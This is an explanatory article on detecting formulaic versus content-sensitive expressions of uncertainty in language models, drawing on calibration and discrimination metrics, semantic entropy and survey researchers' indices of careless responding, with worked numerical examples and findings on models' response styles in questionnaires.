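# Detecting formulaic versus content-sensitive uncertainty expressions in language models

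## What it means for an expression of doubt to track a question

A language model's answers often show how sure the model is, in one of two main forms. Verbalized confidence is a number or category that the model gives when a user asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "fairly confident". A hedge, which linguists also call an epistemic marker, is a word or phrase such as "probably" or "I think" that weakens a claim inside the answer itself. For example, a model asked for the 29th largest city in England might reply "Bournemouth" or "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, and define the doubt in an answer as one minus the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing it worded that way.

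People use these signs to decide which answers to check. That works only if the signs differ between answers that need checking and answers that don't, and a model that adds "I may be wrong, please verify" to everything gives no help with the choice. A statement of doubt or confidence is *formulaic* if it would be much the same whatever item the user had asked about. It is *content-sensitive* if it changes with the particular item. (An item is one question; a task is a set of questions of one kind, such as a dataset or a subject area.)

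Both definitions concern what the model would have said about other items, so a single answer, such as "90% confident", can't show which one applies. An investigator needs the same model's statements about many items, and preferably several about each, because the stated confidence may vary even when the user repeats the same question, and that variation doesn't depend on the question.

### What a statement of doubt could track

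If a model's stated doubt changes from item to item, it might be tracking whether the answer is correct, the model's intrinsic confidence, how hard the item is for answerers in general, or something else. Intrinsic confidence is the model's own uncertainty as estimated from token probabilities, repeated sampling or activations (the numerical states inside the network) rather than from what the model says.

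Difficulty in this sense needs a population. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, take a set $M$ of reference models and define the difficulty of a problem $p$ as the share of them that get it wrong:

$$\hat D_M(p)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\mathbf{1}[\,m\text{ answers }p\text{ incorrectly}\,].$$

Difficulty measured with eight open-weight models agreed only moderately with human-derived difficulty labels on 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, with rank correlations of 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC. So the problems that are generally hard for models differ somewhat from those that are generally hard for people.

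The three targets usually move together, so they are easy to confuse. They differ in two of Bao and colleagues' problems, both tested on the model Qwen3-8B. One problem states that $\sqrt{x+2}=2$ and asks for $(x+2)^2$. Only one of eight reference models missed it, yet Qwen3-8B chose a wrong option on the original wording and the right option on all seven rewordings. Confidence based on difficulty would have been high for the original wording, even though the answer was wrong. The other problem is an equation in a complex number that six of the eight models failed. Qwen3-8B got it right, but seven versions with the same meaning produced the right option twice, a wrong one three times and no readable answer twice. Low stated confidence would have described the model's own state well, even though its original answer was correct.

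A model's intrinsic confidence diverges from a question's general difficulty when the model is much stronger or weaker than the population. A strong model may answer an exam question the same way every time even though most students miss it. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), a study using a large reading and writing test, GPT-5.4 tended to rate items as easier than the test data showed.

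There is some evidence that a model's self-assessment depends a good deal on the general difficulty of the question. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama3-70B would answer it correctly. They then trained Qwen2.5-72B to make the same prediction about Llama. The two were about equally accurate, at 77.6% and 78.2%. If Llama had private information about its own chances, it should have done better than Qwen. Both models were trained to make these predictions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to remarks a chatbot makes unprompted. But it does mean that a content-sensitive statement need not come from introspection, because the model may be relying on signs of difficulty in the question that other models can also use.

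### Estimating intrinsic confidence

Researchers have no direct reading of a model's uncertainty and work with proxies. The cheapest uses token probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer $y$ to a question $x$ gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x).$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, so many studies average the log probabilities instead. Averaging doesn't help with paraphrase. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer but divide the probability between them, so a model's uncertainty about phrasing can look like uncertainty about the answer.

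Written reasoning makes answer-token probability even less reliable as a measure of confidence. Once a model has written "so the length is 3 inches", it is nearly certain to answer "3", right or wrong. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning and found that it worsens probability-based estimates in vision-language models (models that take images as well as text). In text, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, fitted a predictor of correctness to six signals from Qwen3-8B, a model with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. A higher answer-token probability counted towards the answer being right with reasoning off, but towards it being wrong with reasoning on. The reversal did not appear in the 32-billion-parameter version, so it may not be general, but it is reason enough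 not to treat answer-token probability as confidence in a model that reasons first.

A second proxy is agreement between repeated samples. The investigator asks the same question $K$ times with some randomness in the generation and takes the share of answers $a^{(k)}$ that match the most common one, $A^*$:

$$\text{Consistency}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a^{(k)}=A^*].$$

Comparing a model's repeated answers requires only the text, so it works on models whose developers keep probabilities private. It misses mistakes that a model makes every time. Reasoning seems to make such mistakes more common among the errors that remain. On the MATH-500 problems, Althoubi found that two independently drawn wrong answers from Qwen3-8B matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off, and all ten of his comparisons showed a difference in the same direction. Agreement still strongly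 predicted correctness overall in those experiments.

Counting matches is simple for multiple choice and awkward for free text, where two answers may differ in every word and mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by introducing semantic entropy. The procedure samples several answers, puts two of them in the same cluster if each entails the other, adds up the probability in each cluster $c$, and takes the entropy over clusters:

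$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x).$$

When probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each cluster can serve as an estimate of $p(c\mid x)$. Seven samples that all mean the same thing give an entropy of 0. If four mean one thing and three another, the entropy is about 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two clusters. Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of model and task. It averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed on the raw wording, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong answers.

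Semantic entropy depends on the clustering, which can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues show a case where the procedure put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate clusters and so flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Semantic entropy also misses mistakes that a model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 at detecting the varying errors and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on the repeated ones. Ji and colleagues observed that a model that replies "I don't know" in every sample also gets low entropy, because its replies are perfectly consistent. A naive comparison of its words with its entropy would suggest that the model expresses great doubt but has none.

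### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of the answers a model marks "80%", about 80% should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_J$ by stated confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

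$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_j)-\text{conf}(B_j)\bigr|.$$

*Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Draw one correct answer at random, with stated confidence $C^{+}$, and one wrong answer, with confidence $C^{-}$. Then

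$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(C^{+}>C^{-})+\tfrac12\Pr(C^{+}=C^{-}).$$

A value of 0.5 means no information and 1 means perfect separation.

*Faithfulness* is agreement between expressed and intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. Measuring it for hedges requires turning words into numbers, usually a score from 0 to 1 for how decisive a statement sounds to a reader.

An invented example shows how much calibration and discrimination can differ. A model answers 60 easy items with 90% accuracy and 40 hard items with 40% accuracy, so it gets 54 plus 16 right, or 70% overall. It might report its confidence in any of the following three ways.

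| Stated on easy items | Stated on hard items | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 40% | 0 | 0.79 |
| 40% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.21 |

In the top row, all answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so calibration is perfect. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. The 90/40 report has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them, the right answer is easy and the wrong one hard, so the right one has higher confidence. Another 708 pairs are ties and count half, which gives 1,650 out of 2,100, or 0.79. ECE does not distinguish the formulaic report from the content-sensitive one.

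A pattern close to the table's top row appears in real data. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among samples on 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models. After they mapped the stated categories to probabilities, stated confidence had the lower calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070, but only half the resolution, 0.032 against 0.064. Resolution measures how much accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy. In the table, it is 0 for the constant report and 0.06 for the 90/40 report. The stated figures looked well calibrated because they stayed near the models' average accuracy of 28%.

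Calibration error is also easy to correct after the fact, unlike poor discrimination. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), remapping stated confidence to observed accuracy reduced ECE across four models from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. Such remapping could not improve the AUROC of 0.53–0.60, because it does not change how the answers are ranked by confidence. A low ECE is therefore poor evidence that a model's doubt has anything to do with the question.

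### Constant, varying by task, varying by item

Few models are as rigid as the 70% reporter, so it is better to treat formulaicity as a matter of degree. At one end, the statement is constant or nearly constant. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), models put 87–97% of their numerical reports at the top of the scale. Their AUROC still ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, because wrong answers were somewhat more likely to receive one of the few lower reports.

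A model can also vary its stated confidence by task but not by item. Suppose the 60 easy items in the table are all trivia and the 40 hard ones are all olympiad problems. A model that says "90%" to any trivia question and "40%" to any olympiad problem has the same perfect calibration and the same pooled AUROC of 0.79. Within each set, however, its AUROC is 0.5, because it uses one formula for trivia and another for olympiad problems. If the easy and hard items came from a single dataset and had no surface features to distinguish them, the model would have to tell items apart one by one to give the same reports. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns against pooled AUROC because it mixes discrimination within a dataset with differences in difficulty between datasets, and can even reverse the ranking of two methods.

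Averages over a whole task can mislead in the same way. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen answer in 30 models on eight classification tasks. When both were averaged over each combination of model, task and prompt, they correlated at 0.48. Across individual items, the average correlation was 0.135. Even the 0.48 is weak evidence that stated confidence tracks differences between tasks, because the correlation fell to 0.26 among base models and to zero among models trained to follow instructions. Much of it probably reflects the difference between those two kinds of model. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) also found that stated confidence depended far more on which model was answering than on whether it was right, though the models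 judged only three texts.

Even when an expression of doubt varies from question to question, a good score can make it look more informative than it is. A signal may sort hard questions from easy ones and still be nearly useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured this for one signal based on token probabilities. The right answer scored higher than the wrong one about 80% of the time when the two came from different questions, but 58% of the time when they came from the same question.

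A content-sensitive report can also be wrong. The 40/90 report in the table depends on the item as much as the 90/40 report does, but it is wrong about every group of items. A milder version of this may have occurred in Zhang and colleagues' data. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, accuracy was relatively low, but stated confidence followed the models' internal probabilities unusually closely. They suggest that both depended on how familiar the name looked.

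## How survey researchers detect answers given without regard to content

Survey researchers have the same problem with people, because a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't by itself show whether the respondent read the statement. They usually call answers that don't depend on the items careless responding. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (Welz and Alfons, 2023) adopts a definition that covers people who did not read an item, did not understand it or had no motivation to think about it. This definition is close to that of a formulaic expression of doubt, and it can apply to a language model because it doesn't depend on motive.

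Careless answers are different from false ones. Job applicants who exaggerate their virtues have to read each item to know which answer looks good. Denison and Wiernik (2022), in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, treat faking as a separate problem because faked answers are invalid but still depend on the content. The 40/90 report in the earlier example was also wrong but dependent on the content.

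### Response styles and reverse-worded items

A response style is a tendency to use a response scale in one way regardless of the content of the items. Some people agree with most statements, which psychologists call acquiescence. Others favour the ends of the scale or stay near the middle.

Acquiescence is the easiest of these to separate from opinion, because a researcher can ask about the same thing in both directions. Suppose a five-point scale runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A person's opinion $o$ raises the answer to a statement and lowers the answer to its reverse, while a habit of agreeing, $s$, raises both. If $f$ is the answer to the forward statement and $r$ the answer to the reversed one, then

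$$f = 3 + o + s,\qquad r = 3 - o + s,$$

and so

$$o=\frac{f-r}{2},\qquad s=\frac{f+r}{2}-3.$$

Three invented people show what this does.

| | "I double-check my work" | "I rarely look over my work again" | Opinion $o$ | Agreeing $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Carl | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

On the first statement alone, Ana looks more careful than Ben, and Carl looks as careful as Ben. The answers to both statements together show that Ana and Ben have the same opinion of themselves and that Carl has expressed none. A balanced scale extends this method to many items and reverses the wording of half of them, so that a habit of agreeing cancels out of the total.

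Balancing doesn't detect the other two styles. Someone who answers 5 and 1 gets $o=2$ and $s=0$, which could reflect a strong opinion or a tendency to choose the ends of the scale. Someone who answers 3 and 3 gets zero for both, and may be neutral or just choose 3 for everything. To tell these apart, researchers count how often a person uses the endpoints or the midpoint across many items on unrelated subjects, since few people have strong opinions about everything.

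Reverse wording also causes errors. Welz and Alfons note that careless people are especially likely to answer negatively worded items incorrectly. A person who skims past "rarely" in the second statement will contradict their first answer, and the formula will count the contradiction as a habit of agreeing.

### Satisficing

In 1991, Jon Krosnick gave an influential explanation of why people answer survey questions without regard to content. He borrowed the term *satisficing* for giving an answer that seems good enough instead of working out the best one. To answer an attitude question properly, a person has to interpret it, search memory for relevant information, combine the results into a judgment and match that judgment to one of the options.

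In weak satisficing, people go through all of these steps but with less care. They may take the first option that seems reasonable, or agree with whatever the question asserts. In strong satisficing, they skip the memory search and the judgment altogether. They either pick at random or choose an answer that is easy to defend, such as favouring the status quo, giving every item in a list the same rating, or saying "don't know". Krosnick expected satisficing to become more common as the task gets harder, and less common as the person's ability and motivation increase.

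The evidence for the three causes is uneven. *Satisficing*, an early survey report, found more satisficing among people with less cognitive sophistication, as the theory predicts. But it did not find more satisficing on topics that mattered little to respondents, where motivation should have been low.

If Krosnick is right about difficulty, the same person may answer easy questions from their content and hard ones from habit, whereas a response style should affect both. Readers most need expressions of doubt on hard questions, and a check that used only easy items could miss a respondent who falls back on a formula for hard ones.

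### "Don't know", "fifty-fifty" and round numbers

Researchers have found that even survey answers that directly express doubt can be formulaic. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) tested whether a "no opinion" option lets people who have an opinion avoid the work of reporting it. Many experienced researchers had thought the option would improve the data, because people without an opinion would no longer have to invent one. In nine experiments from three household surveys, people chose the option most often when they had less education, put little effort into the survey, or were answering questions late in it. Leaving the option out did not lower the quality of the answers. So a "no opinion" answer depended partly on the respondent and the question's place in the interview, as well as on what the question asked.

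An answer of 50% is similarly ambiguous. When people give chances as percentages, 50 is often far more common than nearby numbers. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many of these people mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of "I have no idea". Taking these answers literally can distort an average. If 90 people out of 100 put the chance of a rare event at 2% and the other ten say 50% because they have no idea, the average is 6.8%, more than three times what most of them said. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, later asked some people who answered 50% whether they thought the two outcomes were equally likely or were just unsure.

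Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari used the same survey in a 2010 study of rounding. They looked at each person's answers to many probability questions to infer how coarsely that person rounds, which a single answer can't show. If someone only says 0, 50 or 100, a "50" from them could stand for anything between 25 and 75. If they also use numbers such as 35 and 65, their "50" probably means something between 47.5 and 52.5.

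### What the detection indices compute

Careless answers can damage a study even when few people give them. Curran (2016), in *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data*, puts the typical share of careless respondents at about 10%. Cao, Finos and colleagues (2023), in *A novel CFA+EFA model to detect aberrant respondents*, report that estimates from individual studies range from 3.5% to 46%. Random answers usually weaken the correlations between items, whereas identical answers to everything usually strengthen them, so it is hard to predict which way careless answers will distort the results.

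These two patterns need different tests. The simplest tests look for too little variation. The *longest run*, or longstring, is the greatest number of identical answers in a row. *Within-person variability* is the standard deviation of a person's answers $x_1,\dots,x_k$ around their own mean $\bar x$:

$$\text{IRV}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(x_j-\bar x)^2}.$$

A low value suggests that the person gave nearly the same answer throughout. *Procedures for Computing Indices of Careless Responding* (Yentes and Wilhelm, 2023), the manual for a free software package, cites one group of researchers that flags low values and another that treats high values as a sign of random answering.

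Other indices detect contradictions. *Even-odd consistency* requires a questionnaire with several scales, each made up of items about one trait. For each respondent, the researcher splits every scale into its odd-numbered and even-numbered items, averages each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across scales. Someone who reads the items and is high on a trait should score high on both halves of its scale.

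*Psychometric synonyms* are pairs of items whose answers correlate strongly across the whole sample, often above 0.60. For each person, the researcher checks whether answers to the first items correlate with answers to the second items across the pairs. *Psychometric antonyms* are pairs with a strong negative correlation, so careful answers should move in opposite directions. Curran also describes semantic versions, in which the researcher chooses pairs by meaning, such as happy and sad, instead of by their correlation in the data.

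*Mahalanobis distance* measures how unusual a person's whole set of answers is. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of answers, $\boldsymbol\mu$ the sample mean and $\mathbf{S}$ the matrix of variances and covariances between items, the distance is

$$D=\sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\top}\mathbf{S}^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)}.$$

Because $\mathbf{S}$ includes the relations between items, the index can detect an unusual combination of individually common answers, such as agreeing both that one is talkative and that one is quiet. A simpler index in the same family, the *person-total correlation*, measures how closely someone's answers rise and fall across the items with the average person's.

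Researchers can also plant items with a known answer. An instructed item specifies which option the respondent should choose, for example "Disagree". A bogus item is a statement that is false of nearly everyone, such as "I have never used a computer". Researchers can also use response time to identify people who answer faster than anyone could read. This method assumes, as Curran states, that there is some minimum time in which a person can complete a survey properly.

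A hypothetical respondent shows why one index is not enough. The questionnaire has three scales of four items, each answered from 1 to 5 and none reverse-worded.

| | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in order | 2, 5, 3, 4 | 4, 1, 5, 3 | 1, 3, 3, 2 |
| Average of first and third | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Average of second and fourth | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The longest run is 2, and the standard deviation is 1.35, so neither index of low variation finds anything odd. For even-odd consistency, both rows of averages have a mean of 3. The deviations are −0.5, 1.5 and −1 in one row and 1.5, −1 and −0.5 in the other. Their products add up to −1.75, and the squared deviations add up to 3.5 in each row, so the correlation is

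$$r=\frac{-1.75}{\sqrt{3.5\times3.5}}=-0.5.$$

A careful person with the same first row might average 3, 4 and 2 in the second, which gives a correlation of 0.94. Three scales are the minimum for this calculation, and a real questionnaire would need more for a stable result.

Suppose another respondent answers 4 to all twelve items. The longest run is 12 and the standard deviation is 0, so both indices flag the person. Even-odd consistency is undefined, because every average is 4 and a correlation with no variation is zero divided by zero. A model that answered "95%" to every question would produce the same result, and an investigator who dropped the undefined cases would remove the clearest example of formulaic answering from the data.

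Splitting the items into odd and even is also arbitrary, and a different split can give a different correlation. The resampled version repeats the calculation over many random splits and averages the results. *A comparison of conventional and resampled personal reliability in detecting careless responding* found this version significantly more accurate than a single split, in both simulated and human data, and recommended 25 splits as enough.

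### How accurate the indices are

Testing an index requires answers known to be careless. For *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) got them by instructing people to answer carelessly. In the first two experiments, about 700 conscripts watched a five-minute video of an actor playing a candidate for a junior military post, then rated his personality on 60 items. One group answered carefully, a second stopped paying attention for the last third, and a third was careless throughout. The careless groups were told to finish quickly without getting caught. The first experiment used a balanced questionnaire, and the second used one with no reverse-worded items.

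A third experiment failed because its instructions did not change people's behaviour as intended. In the fourth and fifth, 962 online workers rated their own personalities twice, and some deliberately answered without effort the second time. The experimenters told them they would get paid anyway.

The table gives the AUROC of each index across the four successful experiments. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen careless set of answers looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen careful one.

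| Index | Careless throughout | Careless in the last third |
|---|---|---|
| Even-odd consistency (resampled) | 0.84–0.93 | 0.77–0.86 |
| Psychometric synonyms | 0.82–0.94 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Psychometric antonyms | 0.81–0.90 | 0.71–0.80 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.73–0.88 | 0.77–0.88 |
| Response time | 0.85–0.92 | chance to 0.69 |
| Longest run | chance to 0.70 | chance to 0.59 |
| Within-person variability | chance to 0.66 | chance or worse |

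The indices that detect contradictions did well in every comparison. The longest run was no better than chance in three of the eight comparisons and scored between 0.58 and 0.70 in the other five. Within-person variability failed in five of the eight, and in one of those it made careful people look more careless than careless ones. Goldammer and colleagues recommend against using either the longest run or within-person variability.

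That recommendation probably doesn't apply to every kind of carelessness. Denison and Wiernik had already objected to a 2020 study by some of the same researchers, which reached a similar conclusion. In that study, one group was told to give the opposite of their true answers, and another was told to answer properly on some pages and choose any option on others. Neither instruction is likely to produce long runs of the same answer, so there was little for run-based indices to detect. Giving the opposite of a true answer also isn't careless, because the person has to read the item first. Some people in real surveys choose the same option again and again, and Denison and Wiernik cite a dataset in which such people made up 3.5% of respondents.

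The 2024 experiments partly answer this objection because their instructions let people choose how to be careless. But the conscripts were also trying to avoid detection, and a long run of identical answers is easy to spot. The longest run detected carelessness somewhat better among the online workers, who had nothing to fear from being caught. It scored 0.70 and 0.69 when they were careless throughout, compared with 0.64 and chance for the conscripts. The two groups differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show that the wish to avoid detection caused the gap. Even so, the results are weak grounds for ignoring long runs from respondents who have no reason to hide them.

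Reverse-worded items matter here too. In the second experiment, both indices of low variation detected careless people no better than chance, even those who were careless throughout. When all the items about a trait are worded in the same direction, a careful person can honestly give many similar answers, so honest agreement is hard to distinguish from habit. The same problem arises when a model answers "95%" to a long series of easy questions, so the series needs some questions that the model is likely to get wrong.

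Planted items worked well only when there were enough of them. Three bogus items scored between 0.62 and 0.83, while eight scored 0.89 for partial carelessness and 0.98 for complete carelessness. Eight instructed items were less accurate, at 0.75 and 0.84 respectively. Such items can also flag careful people as careless, because people sometimes have a sensible reason for an unusual answer.

Combining the indices improved detection. In the first experiment, Goldammer and colleagues set the threshold to wrongly flag 5% of careful people. At that threshold, all the effective indices together caught 69% of those who were careless in the last third, while the three bogus items caught 35%. In a survey of 1,000 people with Curran's typical 10% of careless respondents, the combined test would catch 69 of the 100 careless people and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 careful ones, so about four in ten of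 those flagged would have answered carefully. The combined test reached a perfect score in some later comparisons. The researchers seem to have chosen the weights using the same answers they then classified, so accuracy on new data would probably be lower.

Curran recommends using several indices one after another, each for the pattern it detects best. The indices aren't interchangeable, because people who fail one may be especially likely to pass another. The respondent who answered 4 twelve times gave no contradictory answers to items worded in the same direction, and the one with scattered answers has no long runs.

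A single score for the whole questionnaire can also obscure a change partway through. Many careless people begin by answering properly and stop when they get tired or bored. Welz and Alfons developed a method that looks for the item at which this happens. It trains a small neural network to compress and reconstruct everyone's answers, assuming that the network can learn patterns in careful answers but not in random ones. The method then looks for a point after which one person's answers become harder to reconstruct. In an illustration with 300 items, a simulated person starts answering at random at item 183. A second measure tracks runs of identical answers and also repeating sequences such as 1-2-3-4-5, which the usual measure of the longest identical run would miss.

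### Validity scales in clinical questionnaires

Clinical psychologists build such checks into their questionnaires. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) and the Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI) each contain hundreds of items about symptoms and personality. Some of the scores, called validity scales, describe how the person answered. Clinicians read these first, and if the answers were too inconsistent, they do not interpret the other scores, such as those for depression and paranoia.

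The second edition of the MMPI, which uses true-or-false items, has two scales for consistency. Variable Response Inconsistency counts contradictory answers to pairs of items with similar or opposite meanings, and mainly detects random answering. True Response Inconsistency uses only pairs with opposite meanings, where answering "true" to both or "false" to both is a contradiction. It detects people who give the same answer regardless of an item's content. The PAI has a comparable inconsistency scale with ten pairs of items.

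Both questionnaires also have an infrequency scale, made up of items with an answer that people rarely give. On the MMPI, a person with a high infrequency score may be seriously ill, may be exaggerating, or may have answered at random and so agreed with about half of the rare symptoms. The clinician has to rule out random answering before interpreting the score, and so checks the inconsistency score first. If that is also high, random answering is the likely explanation. If it is normal, the person probably read the items, and the clinician can consider illness and exaggeration.

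Marcus and colleagues (2016), who studied careless answers to a psychopathy questionnaire, explain that someone who answers the validity items carelessly has probably answered the rest carelessly too. The person's psychopathy score is then a poor measure of the trait, and its correlation with any outside measure gets weaker. By the same reasoning, there would be little point in measuring the calibration of confidence reports that hardly vary with the question.

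### What changes when the respondent is a model

Some of these tools depend on facts about people. A language model doesn't get tired or bored, so there is no reason to expect the decline that Welz and Alfons look for later in a questionnaire. The model's later answers may still change if all the items are in one long conversation, because its earlier answers are part of the text it is responding to. An investigator can prevent this by asking each question in a separate conversation.

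Response time has no useful equivalent in language models either. A model's response time depends on the length of its output, the hardware and how many other people are using the service, and there is no minimum reading time below which a model's answer becomes suspicious. The length of its written reasoning is easier to measure, but long reasoning does not show that the confidence stated at the end depends on it.

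Instructed items are also much less useful for testing language models. They work on people because someone who misses the instruction to choose "Disagree" has probably skimmed the other items too. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, so a model may pass every such check and still attach "90% confident" to every answer. Passing shows that the instruction affected the output, not that the question affected the stated confidence.

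Mahalanobis distance and the person-total correlation need a group of careful respondents for comparison. Goldammer and colleagues warn that these indices can flag the wrong people if careless respondents set the norm. For a language model, the obvious comparison group is other models, which may have the same habit the investigator is trying to detect. If most of them report 95% confidence on every question, the indices could flag a model whose confidence varies with the question.

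Models are much easier than people to test repeatedly. People remember a questionnaire, so asking them again is a different test. Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with six rounds of questions to examine, among other things, whether learning the questionnaire changes how much people satisfice. A model keeps no memory of a question from one conversation to the next unless the service adds a memory feature, which an investigator can turn off.

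Survey researchers usually have one answer per item from each person, so they have to judge consistency from different items that should get related answers. With a model, an investigator can ask the same question 20 times, with some randomness in the generation, and then ask it again with one word changed or the options reversed. The identical repeats show how much the stated confidence varies by chance.

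## Response styles in models that answer questionnaires

Much of the evidence on language models' response styles comes from testing whether they can answer surveys in place of people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions in 2020 about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to organisational change. The models received short profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education and position but none of their answers. For each profile, a model completed the whole questionnaire as that person.

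### Fewer strong answers and more middle ones

The employees chose an endpoint of the scale for 27% of their answers and the midpoint for 21%. On average, the models chose endpoints 22 percentage points less often and the midpoint 17 points more often. The models' answers also varied less from item to item, with a standard deviation of 0.79 scale points within a questionnaire, compared with 1.19 for the employees. All 37 models showed all three differences.

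The models differed more in their tendency to agree. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured this tendency by averaging the answers to forward- and reverse-worded statements. On average, the models agreed slightly more than the employees, by 0.24 of the employees' standard deviation. Individual models ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and all six Claude models agreed less than the employees.

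The prompt already told the models to use the full scale, because in pilot runs without that instruction several models defaulted to 3 on five-point items. Asking six models more explicitly to use the extremes and vary like a real person raised endpoint use from 4% to 10% and lowered midpoint use from 37% to 32%, both still far from the employees' rates. Showing the models the complete answers of three real employees had almost no effect.

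A comparison of averages can miss these habits. For the statement "I don't like changes", GPT-5.4 mini answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts, whichever employee it was playing, yet its average of 1.99 was close to the employees' 2.07. Gemini 3 Flash used all five points of the scale, but its answers had almost no relation to those of the employees it was playing (a correlation of −0.10). They followed a formula based on one line of the profile, the employee's rating of how relevant recent changes were to them (a correlation of −0.94). Among the employees themselves, that correlation was only −0.14.

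### Agreement and misread reversals

In *Probable but Not Valid*, a follow-up from October 2026, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 47 generative models and 14 decision models on the same questionnaire. A decision model is a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of writing an answer. To get a single answer from a decision model, the researchers averaged the scale points, weighted by probability, and rounded the result.

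The table compares the employees with the median generative model and three of the decision models. The "forward" and "reversed" columns show how much more each model agreed with forward and reversed statements than the employees did, in standard deviations of the employees' agreement index. The gap is the average answer to forward statements minus the average answer to reversed ones, in scale points.

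| | Endpoints | Midpoint | Forward | Reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 27% | 21% | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Median generative model | 3% | 38% | −1.20 | +1.40 | 1.20 |
| Clef | 0% | 22% | +0.23 | +0.40 | 1.72 |
| Solar Decide Flash | 20% | 35% | +3.41 | +3.68 | 1.05 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 6% | 27% | −0.85 | +6.20 | 0.21 |

Solar Decide Flash agreed much more than the employees with both positive and reversed statements, as a respondent with a habit of agreeing would. Microsoft-Decision-1 also scored high on agreement, but only because of the reversed statements. Its average answer to "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86, compared with 1.86 for the employees. It apparently answered most negated statements as if they were positive. In five of the decision models, almost all the extra agreement came from reversed statements. An investigator who looked only at the combined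 index would have mistaken a reading error for a response style.

The generative models have the opposite problem. Their median shift towards agreement was only 0.21, which makes them look much like people. But the typical model agreed less than the employees with forward statements and more with reversed ones, and these differences nearly cancel. In the formula from the previous section, the habit of agreeing, $s$, barely changes, while the opinion, $o$, shrinks towards zero.

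Some of this caution may be reasonable. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a statistical model to the profiles and answers of 163 other employees, and using a person's profile improved its predictions of their answers by only 1.0%. Anyone who knows that little about a person and must name one number will tend to avoid 1 and 5. But their average answers to forward and reversed statements should still be about right, so the gap between the two averages should stay near 2.00. The median generative model's gap was 1.20, so lack of information about the individual probably isn't the whole explanation.

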